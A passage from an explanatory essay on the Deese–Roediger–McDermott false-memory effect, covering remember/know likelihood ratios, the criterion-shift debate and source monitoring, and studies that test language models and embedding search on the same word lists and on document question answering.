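| "Old" | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| "Remember" | 20 | 1.1 |
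| "Know" | 2.7 | 0.7 |

For lists that participants had recalled, the ratio for "remember" is about 28 against words from unheard lists and 0.98 against critical lures. The large ratios are approximate because they depend on a rate that Roediger and McDermott rounded to 2 per cent, so the ratio of 20 could be anything from 16 to 27. The ratios close to 1 do not depend on that rate.

A remember response was therefore strong evidence that a word was not from an unheard list, but almost no evidence that it was not a critical lure. If a test has equal numbers of heard words and words from unheard lists, a remember response makes the odds about 20 to 1 that the person heard the word. If the test has equal numbers of heard words and critical lures, a remember response leaves the odds roughly even.

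The comparison with critical lures is the relevant one for reports about documents, because a label would be useful mainly for claims that fit the document. The lures are the closest human equivalent of such claims, and the remember response failed to distinguish them from studied words.

### Why people remembered the missing word

Roediger and McDermott drew their first explanation from work Underwood published in 1965. Someone who hears "hot" may think of "cold" and later believe that "cold" was on the list. Someone who hears 15 words associated with sleep has 15 occasions to think of "sleep". Mistaking that thought for a word they heard is a failure of reality monitoring, the ability to judge whether a memory came from perception or imagination.

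People may also form the association without noticing. Many theories treat memory as a network in which hearing one word partly activates the words linked to it. Activation from the whole list would converge on "sleep" and make it familiar by the time of the test. This explains why people call the word old, but familiarity alone should produce know responses rather than remember responses. Roediger and McDermott suggested that the large number of remember responses might mean that students had consciously thought of the word during the list. A student who thought "sleep" between "snore" and "pillow" would be remembering a real moment, and would be wrong only in believing that the word was on the tape.

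Roediger and McDermott thought the most promising explanation of the false remembering was a theory by Jacoby and two colleagues. On this theory, people infer that they are remembering when something comes to mind easily and vividly, rather than simply finding a label on the memory that marks it as real. If "sleep", which was not on the list, comes to mind easily and a student can imagine how it would have sounded in the speaker's voice, the student will probably claim to remember hearing it.

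Earlier recall seems to have strengthened the illusion. When students had tried to recall a list, they said "remember" to 58 per cent of its lures, compared with 38 per cent when they had not. If they had written a lure down during recall, they later called it old 93 per cent of the time and said they remembered it 73 per cent of the time. These high rates may partly reflect differences between lists, since a list that produces false recall is also likely to produce false recognition. Students may also have remembered writing the word and mistaken this for hearing it, although the instructions told them not to count such memories.

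Roediger and McDermott also described work by McClelland on networks of simple processing units, an early kind of artificial neural network. These networks store an event as a pattern of activity. If the words associated with sleep produce the same pattern as "sleep" itself, the stored pattern contains no information about whether "sleep" occurred, so asking a better question at the time of the test would not help.

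Researchers still disagree about the cause. Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, review three theories of the effect, now named after Deese, Roediger and McDermott. One combines spreading activation with imperfect monitoring of where that activation came from. Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store both the gist of a list, meaning its general sense, and a record of the exact words. "Sleep" matches the gist, which outlasts the record of the words. The third theory holds that people compare a test word with everything in memory at once, and "sleep" seems familiar because it resembles many of the words they heard. Coane and colleagues conclude that none of the three readily explains all the results.

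### The same word, heard and unheard

No list in the 1995 experiments included "sleep", so they could compare responses to "sleep" only with responses to words students had heard, such as "pillow". Someone who wants to know whether "sleep" was on the tape needs to compare responses to it when it was there with responses when it was not.

Miller and Wolford (1999), in *The Role of Criterion Shift in False Memory*, repeated the second experiment with 24 students at Dartmouth College. In their version, the critical word replaced one of its associates in eight of the 12 themed lists that each student heard. They also added lists of unrelated words. The percentages below are remember responses.

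| Type of word | When heard | When not heard | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical words, such as "sleep" | 80 | 44 | 1.8 |
| Other words related to the list | 72 | 14 | 5 |
| Unrelated words | 44 | 3 | 15 |

So a "remember" response to a critical word was some evidence that the student had heard it. It was better evidence than a plain "old" response, because students called 97 per cent of critical words old when they had heard them and 81 per cent when they had not, a ratio of only 1.2. A "know" response was evidence that the student had not heard the critical word, since students gave it to 17 per cent of heard words and 37 per cent of unheard ones.

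A ratio of 1.8 is still weak. If a word had a 50 per cent chance of being on the tape, a remember response raises that probability to about 65 per cent for "sleep" and about 94 per cent for an unrelated word. The ratio falls steadily as the unheard words become more closely related to the list, so a remember response gradually becomes less informative rather than suddenly failing at some level of familiarity.

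### Did people only lower their standard?

Miller and Wolford used these results to argue that most of the errors were not false memories. In their view, students notice that the lists have themes, so when a test word fits a theme, the students think it was probably on the list and accept it on weaker evidence. Miller and Wolford suggested that the second cut-off, which separates "remember" from "know", might move in the same way.

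If this is right, people's memories contain better information than their responses suggest, and they might recover it by using a stricter standard. If the lists instead make "sleep" feel just like a word they heard, a stricter standard would exclude real memories along with the false ones.

Miller and Wolford based their case on signal-detection measures. For each type of word, they estimated the gap in memory strength between heard and unheard words, and the standard students set for how strong a memory had to be before they called a word old. The gaps were similar, at 1.37 for critical words, 1.63 for related words and 1.34 for unrelated words. The estimated standards differed greatly, from −1.19 for critical words to 0.42 for unrelated words, where a negative number means a lenient standard.

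Wixted and Stretch (2000), in *The Case Against a Criterion-Shift Account of False Memory*, showed that two different models predict the same percentages of "old" responses, so these figures cannot be used to choose between them. In the first model, hearing a word adds 1 unit of strength, and its associates on the list add 2 units for a critical word, 1 for a related word and none for an unrelated word. A single cut-off of 1.5 applies to every word. In the second, associates add no strength, but people use a different cut-off for each type of word. Both models use a standard deviation of 1.

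| Type of word | Single cut-off: average strength if heard / not heard | Shifting cut-off: average strength if heard / not heard | "Old" responses in both models (%) if heard / not heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 / 2, cut-off 1.5 | 1 / 0, cut-off −0.5 | 93 / 69 |
| Related | 2 / 1, cut-off 1.5 | 1 / 0, cut-off 0.5 | 69 / 31 |
| Unrelated | 1 / 0, cut-off 1.5 | 1 / 0, cut-off 1.5 | 31 / 7 |

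In both models, the measured standard looks lenient for critical words because it gives the cut-off's position relative to the strengths of those words. Raising the strengths therefore affects it in the same way as lowering the cut-off.

Wixted and Stretch therefore looked for other evidence of whether people change their standard from one word to the next. In an earlier study, they had shown people red words five times and blue words once. Everyone knew that the red words had appeared more often, so it would have been sensible to demand a stronger memory before accepting a red word. Yet false alarms were nearly equal, at 20 per cent for red words and 18 per cent for blue ones in one experiment, and 13 and 15 per cent in another. People did adjust their standard when the strong and weak words were on separate lists. Wixted and Stretch argued that if people do not change their standard for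 something as obvious as colour, they are unlikely to change it more than 40 times in a 72-word test because of a subtle difference between "needle" and "thimble". They accepted that this did not rule out such changes.

Miller and Wolford had some evidence that standards change. In free recall, students produced the missing critical word for 68 per cent of lists before they had heard any list that contained its critical word, but for only 32 per cent afterwards. Miller and Wolford suggested that students became stricter because they had learnt how memorable a critical word is when it does appear. Wixted and Stretch replied that hearing a critical word on one list should, if anything, make people more ready to believe that others had appeared.

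A more direct test is to tell people about the trick. In *Associative false recognition occurs without strategic criterion shifts*, Gallo, Roediger and McDermott (2001) warned some people after they had studied the lists and told them to avoid falsely recognising critical words. When the lists had never contained critical words, the warning reduced the errors, since people could simply reject any word that summed up a theme. The warning had little effect when half the lists had contained their critical word, because that strategy would not work and people had to consult their memories. Since these people were trying to avoid the error, Gallo and colleagues concluded that generous guessing could not have caused it.

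*The Strategic Nature of False Recognition in the DRM Paradigm* (Miller, Guerin and Wolford, 2011) proposed that people use only two standards, a lenient one for words that seem related to a theme and a strict one for the rest. If so, a warning about critical words may fail because people do not treat those words as a separate group. When Miller and colleagues based their warnings on the two standards, false recognition fell significantly. The proposal also weakens the objection about subtle differences, because people would judge "needle" and "thimble" by the same standard.

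Later studies partly support each side. *Strategic responding in false recognition tasks and the role of reasoning* reports that people sometimes relied on a word's relatedness to the lists when they thought this would help them, and that explicit knowledge of the themes increased false recognition. However, Starns, Hicks and Marsh studied why false memories become rarer when people study a list several times. In *Repetition effects in associative false recognition*, they concluded that standards based on themes are "the exception, not the rule".

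A lower standard probably contributes to the errors but is unlikely to explain all of them. The strongest evidence for this is Gallo and colleagues' result, because people kept making the errors even when they had a reason to stop and could not succeed by rejecting every theme word. Miller and colleagues' result is still a reason to think that instructions can help. Under ordinary instructions, the likelihood ratio is the same whether the speaker has a false memory or a lenient standard, so someone who hears "I remember 'sleep'" learns little about what was on the tape.

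### How general the effect is

The effect is one of the most reliable in the psychology of memory. Coane and colleagues report that researchers have used the procedure in thousands of studies, including studies of different age groups and of people with dementia. The effect appears in many languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Four or five related words can be enough to produce it. It can last for weeks or months, and it recurs when the same people are tested again. False remembering is also common. Dehon (2012), in *Illusory Recollection*, cites many later experiments in which people gave remember responses to critical lures, though a remember response does not show what details they had in mind.

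People differ in how often they make the error. Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, used several tests to measure how well a large group of people could recall the details that distinguish similar experiences. Those with higher scores recalled more of the studied words and fewer of the missing ones.

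Lists also differ in how often they produce false memories. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested the 24 lists from 1995 and 12 newer ones. According to Dehon, false recall ranged from 10 to 65 per cent and false recognition from 27 to 84 per cent. The ratio of about 1 is therefore an average for lists that Roediger and McDermott had built to produce errors, and would presumably have been higher with weaker lists.

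Some psychologists doubt that word lists reveal much about false memories of complicated life events. Dehon replies that people who make more errors with the lists also tend to make more in other tests of false memory, including tests about their own past. Roediger and McDermott thought their results were, if anything, more worrying because they came from a laboratory. Their students were practised at memorising, knew a test was coming and took it soon after hearing the words.

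For a document, the strength of the lure matters more than the setting. A report on Nintendo rarely suggests one missing fact as strongly as 15 words suggest "sleep", so a model's labels might be more informative on ordinary documents than the 1995 ratio implies. They would be least informative where the document strongly suggests something it omits, and readers are also least likely to suspect an error there.

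## Judging where a memory came from by its details

A student who answers "remember" reports only a conclusion, and in the 1995 experiments those answers were almost useless for telling critical lures from words the students had heard. The details behind the conclusion might be more useful. A student who heard "pillow" on the tape may recall the speaker's voice, but one who only thought of "sleep" has no such sound to recall. Psychologists have therefore asked people what they remember about a word, and have looked for ways to make people use those details in their judgements.

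### How people infer a source

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye laid the basis for this approach in 1981 with a theory of reality monitoring, the ability to tell perception from imagination. In 1993, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out a broader source-monitoring framework, which covers any judgement about where a memory came from. The encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* gives everyday examples, such as deciding whether one took a medicine or only thought about taking it.

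According to the framework, people have to infer where a memory came from because it carries no label naming its source. *Monitoring what is real* describes the details they use, which include sights and sounds, the time and place, meaning and emotion, and traces of their own thinking. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it came from the radio. On average, memories of imagined events contain less sensory detail and more traces of the thinking that produced them than memories of real events do.

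People can judge where a memory came from quickly, by how familiar it feels, or slowly, by checking it against other things they know. In *Escape from illusion*, Dodson, Koutstaal and Schacter (2000) describe how the cartoonist Garry Trudeau distinctly remembered family and friends calling him, worried, when they learned his draft number during the Vietnam War. He believed this for several years, until he asked the supposed callers and none of them remembered calling. He concluded that he had imagined their concern and had really been out having a few beers. His memory was vivid enough for a remember response, and he corrected it only by asking other people.

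*Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories* (Raye and Johnson, 1980) gives some reason to expect details to help with word lists. Students in the study could tell their own contributions from things they had heard more easily than they could tell apart things from two outside sources. If a student thinks of "sleep" while listening to the tape, the memory of that thought should differ from a memory of the tape in the same way.

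One theory is that people weigh several details together. The likelihood ratio shows why this could work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people recall the speaker's voice for 60 per cent of heard words and 40 per cent of lures, a ratio of 1.5. They recall a position in the list for 50 per cent of heard words and 25 per cent of lures, a ratio of 2. If the two details occur independently, recalling both has a ratio of

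(0.60 ÷ 0.40) × (0.50 ÷ 0.25) = 1.5 × 2 = 3

Several weak details can together give fairly strong evidence of where a memory came from, because the strength of the evidence from each detail can be multiplied. This doesn't work if the details come from one mistake. For instance, a student might remember the voice that said "snore" and its position near the end of the list, and attach both to "sleep".

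Confusing a thought with a perception cannot explain all false recognition. Dodson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people studied many pictures of cars, shoes and other objects, and later falsely recognised new pictures from the same categories. They are very unlikely to have imagined those exact pictures beforehand. More probably, they remembered what the pictures had in common and little about each one. But the errors were considerably rarer than with word lists, so thinking of the missing word may well add to false recognition of words.

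### Asking people what they remember

Norman and Schacter (1997), in *False recognition in younger and older adults*, repeated the 1995 experiment with 24 Harvard students and 24 people with an average age of 68. Half of the participants had to explain their answers by writing down exactly what they remembered about the presentation of each word they claimed to remember. If false remember responses came only from a strong feeling of familiarity, people should have noticed that they had nothing to write and withdrawn the response.

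The table gives the percentage of words that received a remember response.

| Group | Heard words | Critical lures | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no explanation | 53 | 39 | 1.4 |
| Students, explanation | 54 | 32 | 1.7 |
| Older people, no explanation | 51 | 58 | 0.9 |
| Older people, explanation | 55 | 59 | 0.9 |

Having to explain made no significant difference to remember responses. The fall from 39 to 32 per cent among the students could easily be chance with so few people in each group. Even if the fall was real, the students who gave explanations were not more sceptical about the lures, because they called more of them old overall. They answered "know" to 45 per cent of the lures, compared with 26 per cent among the other students.

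Most of the explanations people wrote, for heard words and lures alike, mentioned related words or thoughts. One person remembered "needle" because it came in the same list as "thread". Another remembered "thief" because hearing "stop" had brought to mind someone screaming "stop thief". Such memories may be accurate, but they are not memories of hearing "needle" or "thief". Explanations for heard words occasionally mentioned details such as the sound of "candy" or that "nurse" came towards the end of its list, but explanations for lures almost never included details of this kind.

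A judge who ignored related words and thoughts could therefore have rejected nearly all the false claims, but would also have rejected most of the true ones, because people seldom mentioned sounds or positions even for words they had heard.

In Norman and Schacter's second experiment, whenever people thought a word was old, they rated six aspects of their memory of it, from 1 for no memory to 7 for a vivid one. The table shows the average ratings for words that people were sure they had heard.

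| What people rated | Students: heard words | Students: lures | Older people: heard words | Older people: lures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound of the word | 4.25 | 3.35 | 4.58 | 4.14 |
| Position in the list | 5.02 | 4.14 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| Words just before or after it | 4.45 | 4.11 | 3.61 | 3.58 |
| Their reaction to it | 5.18 | 4.61 | 4.94 | 4.59 |
| Association with other listed words | 6.47 | 6.22 | 6.21 | 6.12 |
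| A specific thought about it | 5.32 | 4.72 | 5.19 | 4.79 |

The students rated sound and position about 0.9 points higher for heard words than for lures. Their ratings for reactions and thoughts also differed reliably between the two. They gave associations with other words the highest ratings, but these ratings did not distinguish heard words from lures. For older people, the gaps in sound and position were about half as large or smaller, which fits with their greater tendency to recall words that nobody had spoken.

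The students still gave an average rating of 3.35 to the sound of words that were not on the recording. Norman and Schacter suggest that people attached details of words they had heard to these words. If so, a student may be remembering a real voice that was saying a different word.

These differences would be hard to use to test a single memory. The standard errors imply that students' average ratings for sound had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across students. A rating of 4 might come from a cautious student who heard the word or from a generous student who did not. The rating would be more informative alongside the same student's ratings of other words.

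Mather, Henkel and Johnson (1997), in *Evaluating characteristics of false memories*, compared ratings of this kind with remember-know judgements. They too found that memories of lures contained less auditory detail and fewer remembered feelings and reactions than memories of heard words. When the lists mixed words from different themes and people rated their memories instead of making remember-know judgements, they also recognised lures significantly less often than heard words. Mather and colleagues concluded that false memories depend both on how people acquire them and on how thoroughly they examine them.

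More detailed questions therefore bring out a difference that is largely lost when people choose between the two labels, but people make limited use of it. Jou and Flores (2013), in *How are false memories distinguishable from true memories in the Deese–Roediger–McDermott paradigm?*, reviewed the wider literature and likewise found that false memories feel compellingly like true ones but differ from them in many measurable ways, including in brain activity. In a 1996 study that Norman and Schacter describe, heard words and lures activated the same structures in the inner part of the temporal lobes, but activity in regions involved in rehearsing sounds differed between the two.

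### What makes false memories rarer

Changing what people store has worked better than questioning them about it afterwards. In a 1996 experiment by McDermott, which Dodson and colleagues summarise, people heard and recalled the same words five times. False recall of the critical lure, a word missing from the list, fell from 57 to 32 per cent, while correct recall rose from about 40 to nearly 80 per cent. People were more likely to recall the lure than a word they had heard at first, but less than half as likely by the end.

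Repetition may have let people who had wrongly recalled "sleep" listen for it the next time and notice that it was missing. It may also have let people store more detail about each listed word, which would make "sleep" seem less like the others. Older people recognised more of the heard words after repeated study but made no fewer false claims about lures. Dodson and colleagues think older people had difficulty storing and recollecting the details of individual words.

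When people think about the meaning of each word in a list, they remember more of the list but have just as many false memories, or more. *Critical lure source details are “correctly” attributed* describes an experiment in which instructions to study what is particular to each word raised correct recognition and lowered false recognition of lures, apparently because people monitored their memories better.

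The number of related words in a list also affects false recognition. When lists contained four related words, people in an experiment by Arndt and Hirshman recognised 58 per cent of studied words and falsely recognised 41 per cent of lures. With 16 related words, the figures were 61 and 67 per cent. The likelihood ratio for calling a word old fell from 1.4 to 0.9, almost entirely because people falsely recognised more lures.

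Warnings have also had limited effect outside Gallo and colleagues' experiment. Dodson and colleagues report that a general warning at the time of the test, to look out for related words, did not reduce false recognition. Warnings given before study did not eliminate the error either, even when people heard only one list and judged one word immediately afterwards.

Changing the answer options on a test can also reduce memory errors with other materials. In one experiment, people studied pictures of things such as cars and cats and took a test three days later. They falsely recognised fewer new pictures of cats when they could answer "new but related" rather than only "old" or "new". Questions about sources also help eyewitnesses. People who see slides of a stop sign and then read a description that wrongly mentions a yield sign often claim to have seen the yield sign. They make fewer such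 errors when they have to say whether they saw each item, read about it, or did both.

Dodson and colleagues infer that people tend to rely on familiarity unless the question directs them to more specific information. They add that specific questions have little effect with the word lists because memories of the lures are so similar to memories of the heard words. A more specific question can therefore help people use details they remember but aren't using, but it can't help them separate two memories whose details are nearly identical.

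### Missing details as evidence

Pictures give people such details. When a picture accompanies each word on the list, people falsely recognise far fewer lures. Schacter, Israel and Racine (1999), in *Suppressing False Recognition in Younger and Older Adults*, attribute this to a "distinctiveness heuristic". People who studied pictures expect to remember one for every word they studied, so if they remember no picture for "sleep", they conclude that the word was not on the list. The pictures reduce false recognition in both younger and older people.

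Speaking has a similar effect. Dodson and Schacter showed two groups a list of words, which one group also said aloud and the other also heard. Those who spoke made fewer false claims about lures, presumably because they expected to remember having said a word. Seeing a list instead of hearing it can also help. According to *The modality effect in false recognition*, people are better at distinguishing words they thought of from words they saw than from words they heard.

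A missing detail is stronger evidence against a memory when real memories usually include that detail. In the earlier example, people recalled the voice for 60 per cent of heard words and 40 per cent of lures. They therefore failed to recall it for 40 per cent of heard words and 60 per cent of lures, so a missing voice has a likelihood ratio of 0.67 (0.40 ÷ 0.60), which is weak evidence against a word. Suppose that people recall a picture for 90 per cent of studied words and 10 per cent of lures. A missing picture has a ratio of 0.11 (0.10 ÷ 0.90). If the word had an even chance of being on the list, the missing picture makes the odds 9 to 1 against it.

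The rule also works when a new word is familiar from earlier in the test. In another experiment by Dodson and Schacter, each new word appeared twice during the test. The researchers told participants that any repeated word must be new, but people who had studied only words still called many of these words old. They seem to have mistaken seeing a word earlier in the test for having studied it. People who had studied pictures made fewer of these errors.

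Dodson and colleagues call the effect of pictures on false recognition of lures dramatic, but pictures reduce these errors without eliminating them. They also suggest another possible reason for some of the improvements, which is that richer memories of studied items make new items seem less similar to them. People might then reject "sleep" because it feels less familiar, without noticing that a picture is missing. The rule also fails when someone imagines the expected detail, as Trudeau apparently imagined the phone calls.

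The same reasoning applies to documents. Nearly every claim that a document supports can be traced to a particular place and wording in it, so failing to find either is strong evidence that the document doesn't support the claim. This is one reason to ask a model for a quotation instead of a "remember" or "know" label. A model can usually consult the document while it answers, unlike a person taking a memory test.

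### Models judging who supplied a word

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave a reality-monitoring test to six open models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters. The others were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, and a Llama 4 model that uses only some of its parameters for each word. All six are small or mid-sized and well behind the strongest models of 2026, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

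The materials were pairs of related words from 36 lists of the kind that Roediger and McDermott used. For half of the pairs, the model received both words and had to copy the second. For the rest, it received the first word and had to fill a blank with a word of its own. It then labelled the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

When the question came straight after each pair, the models correctly identified all 1,728 words they had produced. The input still showed whether the second word had been blank, so they did not have to infer the source from the qualities of a memory, as people do. Their accuracy varied for words they had been given. One of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma models identified 48 per cent of these correctly when it did the steps of the task one at a time, while Llama 3.3 identified 100 per cent.

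Perfect accuracy for self-generated words therefore did not make every source report reliable. The answer "external" was always correct, because the models never gave it for their own words. The answer "internal" was less informative from a model that often gave it for supplied words too. The Gemma model that scored 48 per cent gave it for all of its own words and 52 per cent of the supplied ones. If the two kinds of word were equally common, a word this model labelled "internal" was only about twice as likely to be its own as to be supplied.

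Many of the errors began when a model miscopied a word it had been given. It was then much more likely to label the word as its own, which was partly correct, since it had produced the word it wrote. Ranjan and colleagues estimated that, without these copying errors, accuracy for supplied words would have been about 91 per cent for the weakest model and at least 95 per cent for the others they could assess reliably.

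But misreading did not explain everything. When the weakest model did all the steps in one reply, it misread 63 per cent of the supplied words but correctly identified the source of every word it copied accurately. When it did the steps one at a time, it misread only 10 per cent, but it correctly identified the source of just 54 per cent of the words it copied accurately.

In the second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Half of the runs included feedback on each answer. In the runs without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76 per cent of supplied words but only 38 per cent of their own.

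| Model's answer | Supplied words (%) | Model's own words (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "External" | 76 | 62 | 1.2 |
| "Internal" | 24 | 38 | 0.6 |

Ranjan and colleagues interpret the reversal as support for the source-monitoring framework, because supplied words should have richer perceptual and contextual features. But the table suggests that the models were mainly biased towards answering "external", whatever the source. The paper's signal-detection analysis also supports this, since most of the models could barely distinguish the two kinds of word without feedback. One Gemma model called all of its own words "external" in 376 of 400 runs. People given similar word pairs also tend to mistake imagined words for ones they saw, though their accuracy is usually well above chance.

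Llama 3.3 did much better. The gap between its supplied and self-generated words averaged 2.0 standard deviations after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. With a gap of 2, an unbiased judge would classify about 84 per cent of each kind of word correctly. The larger Llama 4 model did not share this advantage, so total size alone does not explain it.

The delay also differed from a delay for a person because the questions came later in the same conversation, so a model could in principle use the earlier text to identify who had supplied a word. However, Ranjan and colleagues left the input length limit at the software's default. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the model may have had to answer without the relevant part. Llama 3.3's results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the experiment cannot fully establish whether a model failed to use the evidence or no longer had it.

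Feedback brought average accuracy to about 57 per cent for both kinds of word, but its effects varied widely between models. One small Gemma model began to reverse its answers and did worse than chance. Llama 3.3 became slightly more accurate after 10 pairs, but it then tended to give higher confidence ratings when it was wrong. Feedback also increased misreading.

When the models judged each word immediately, they were more confident in correct answers than in incorrect ones. After the delay, this difference almost vanished, averaging 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was correct. Trusting only the confident source reports would have barely helped a user avoid incorrect ones.

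Related words produce false memories in people, but relatedness had almost no effect on these models' source judgements in either experiment, and more closely related pairs led to slightly fewer misreadings in the immediate test. However, every word the models judged had appeared in the conversation, written by either the experimenters or the model, so none was a critical lure (a related word that was never presented).

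## Word lists given to language models

Two studies from 2025 gave language models much the same test that Roediger and McDermott gave their students. Most of the models did far better than people, probably because a model still has access to the word list in its input when it answers.

### The 1995 test with models as subjects

Six open models took the test in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025). The first message of a conversation contained 12 themed lists, each without its critical word. Each of the next 168 messages tested one word, and the model had to answer "Z" if the word had been on a list and "M" if it had not. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

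The table gives the percentage of each kind of word that each model placed on a list. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Listed words | Critical lures | Other unlisted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 99.8 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 99.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.1 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 99.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 98.3 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
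| Qwen2, 72 billion | 99.7 | 0 | 0 |

The larger model in each family almost never made the error. The smaller Gemma model showed a weak form of the human pattern, accepting one lure in five but no other unlisted word. The smaller Qwen model accepted more lures than any other model, but it accepted other unlisted words just as often. Its errors therefore reflect a general tendency to say yes rather than an effect of the lists' themes.

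De Langis and colleagues suggest that the larger models did well because they encode information more reliably than human short-term memory does. A simpler explanation is that the lists remained in the input while the models answered. This would also explain why accuracy did not decline significantly over the 168 questions.

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a total of 120 words from eight of the 1995 lists. The test had 48 words: 24 studied words, 12 critical lures (eight of them belonging to studied lists), and 12 ordinary words from lists the model had not seen. The model took the test immediately in one condition and after solving some arithmetic problems in the other.

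GPT-4.1 called every studied word old in both conditions. It called 11.4 per cent of critical lures old, compared with 5.3 per cent of other unstudied words. Cao and colleagues describe this as consistent with the human effect. The direction is the same, but the students in 1995 called critical lures old far more often. The likelihood ratio of an "old" response for studied words against critical lures was about 9 for GPT-4.1 and about 1 for the students.

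For a model, the arithmetic only adds text after the list, as the delay does in Ranjan and colleagues' experiment. A perfect score afterwards is therefore not evidence that the model retained anything.

Two small open models in the same study rejected every critical lure, which seems to conflict with the errors of the small models in the table, but each was tested only once per condition. A model that accepts 7 per cent of lures would reject all eight from the studied lists more than half the time (0.93⁸ = 0.56).

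### Why search by meaning accepts the missing word

Text-embedding models make the error much more often. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. Many search systems store an arrow for each document and return the documents whose arrows are closest to the query's.

Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, applied the embedding model BGE-large to all 24 of the 1995 lists. They counted a test word as recognised if it was similar enough to the words on a list, and set the cut-off so that no unrelated word passed. Of the 24 critical lures, 14 passed (58.3 per cent). In a second paper, *The Price of Meaning* (2026), a smaller embedding model accepted 5 of the 24 lures. The two papers give different cut-offs for the same BGE-large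 result, 0.82 and 0.864, so the exact setting is uncertain.

Ray Barman and colleagues present 58 per cent as close to a human rate of about 55 per cent, which is how often the students in 1995 falsely recalled the lures. The embedding test is closer to recognition than to recall, and the students made more errors in recognition.

The second paper contains a proof of why a cut-off cannot solve the problem. Suppose a search gives three listed words scores of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82, and the cut-off is 0.80, so all three pass. The arrow for "sleep" lies among the arrows for these words, because its meaning overlaps with all of theirs. If it is exactly a weighted average of them, its score is the same weighted average of their scores:

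score("sleep") = a₁ × 0.90 + a₂ × 0.86 + a₃ × 0.82

The weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ are zero or more and add up to 1. An average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it, so "sleep" scores at least 0.82. Any cut-off high enough to reject it would also reject at least one listed word.

In practice, the arrow for "sleep" will be a small distance δ from the average. If the query's arrow has a length of 1, this can lower the score for "sleep" by at most δ. With a δ of 0.01, "sleep" still scores at least 0.81 and passes. The lure is certain to pass whenever δ is smaller than the margin by which the lowest-scoring listed word passes, which is 0.02 here.

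Ray Barman and colleagues report that this condition held for all 24 lures, but ten lures failed at the cut-off that excluded unrelated words. The proof implies that at least one word in each of those ten lures' lists also failed at that cut-off or only just passed.

A search system won't necessarily report words it never stored. A search for "sleep" returns "bed" and "tired", which are in the store. The system falsely reports "sleep" only if it treats these close matches as proof that "sleep" itself was there.

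A model that reads the list can do better. Ray Barman and colleagues gave the lists to Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and asked whether each lure was in its list. It never accepted one. Inside the model, the lures were still hard to distinguish from the listed words by overall similarity, but the model also had the exact words in its input. Cao and colleagues explain that language models compare the text they are processing with everything earlier in the input, and that some of their components specialise in finding earlier text that matches. These components can find an exact match for a listed word such as "pillow", but not for a lure such as "sleep".

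Keyword search avoids the error in the same way, by comparing words rather than meanings. It accepted no lures, but it agreed with search by meaning on only 15.5 per cent of queries. A system that used only keywords would miss a passage that makes the same point in different words.

### Looking and remembering

This is the first difference from the human task. A student who hears "sleep" on the test has to judge a past event from memory. A model can usually search the list, so its "remember" may mean only that it found the word. That answer could be more reliable than a student's, but it would depend on how easy the word was to find.

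Finding a single word in a list of 120 is very easy, but checking a claim about a contract may require a model to match different wordings or combine several clauses. Good performance on word lists is therefore weak evidence about a model's reports on long or complicated documents.

In another experiment, Cao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on a task where finding familiar words is not enough. They gave it 980 invented facts, each placing an object with a nonsense name in a location with a nonsense name. Each name appeared in between one and 20 facts. The model then judged 1,960 pairs of objects and locations in one long conversation. Half the pairs came from the facts, and half combined an object and a location from different facts.

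| Pairs on the test | Real pairs accepted (%) | Recombined pairs accepted (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names from one fact each | 97.0 | 16.9 | 5.7 |
| Names from 20 facts each | 98.8 | 52.5 | 1.9 |
| First seventh of the test | 95.5 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| Last seventh of the test | 99.0 | 64.9 | 1.5 |

The model still accepted nearly all the real pairs but became much worse at rejecting pairs made of familiar parts, even though the evidence was in its input. Cao and colleagues compare this to theories in which familiarity adds up across everything a person has studied. The rise during the test may have a similar cause, since every question added another mention of the same names. These recombined pairs are a closer counterpart to critical lures than "sleep" is, because a model cannot reject them by searching for a single word.

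### Very long inputs

Looking through the input also becomes less reliable as the input grows. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open models on documents that a program had generated from a database of invented facts. Some questions were about entities that appeared nowhere in the documents, or details left out of a particular document. The correct response to these questions was to say that the information was missing.

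With inputs of 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words, the best model made up answers to 1.2 per cent of these questions. With 128,000 tokens, the same model did so for 3.2 per cent. Only 11 models took the test with 200,000 tokens, and all made up answers to more than 10 per cent of the questions. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the rate rose from 7.0 to 10.3 per cent for the best of these 11 and from 7.0 to 69.5 per cent for GLM 4.6. The model with the lowest rate at 32,000 tokens did not take the longest test, so comparing the best scores at each length overstates the effect of length.

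Roig also found that a model can be good at finding facts but bad at noticing when they are missing. At the shortest length, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 90 per cent of questions about facts in a single document but made up answers to 53 per cent of questions about missing information. A test with only the first kind of question would have made the model's reports look more reliable than they were.

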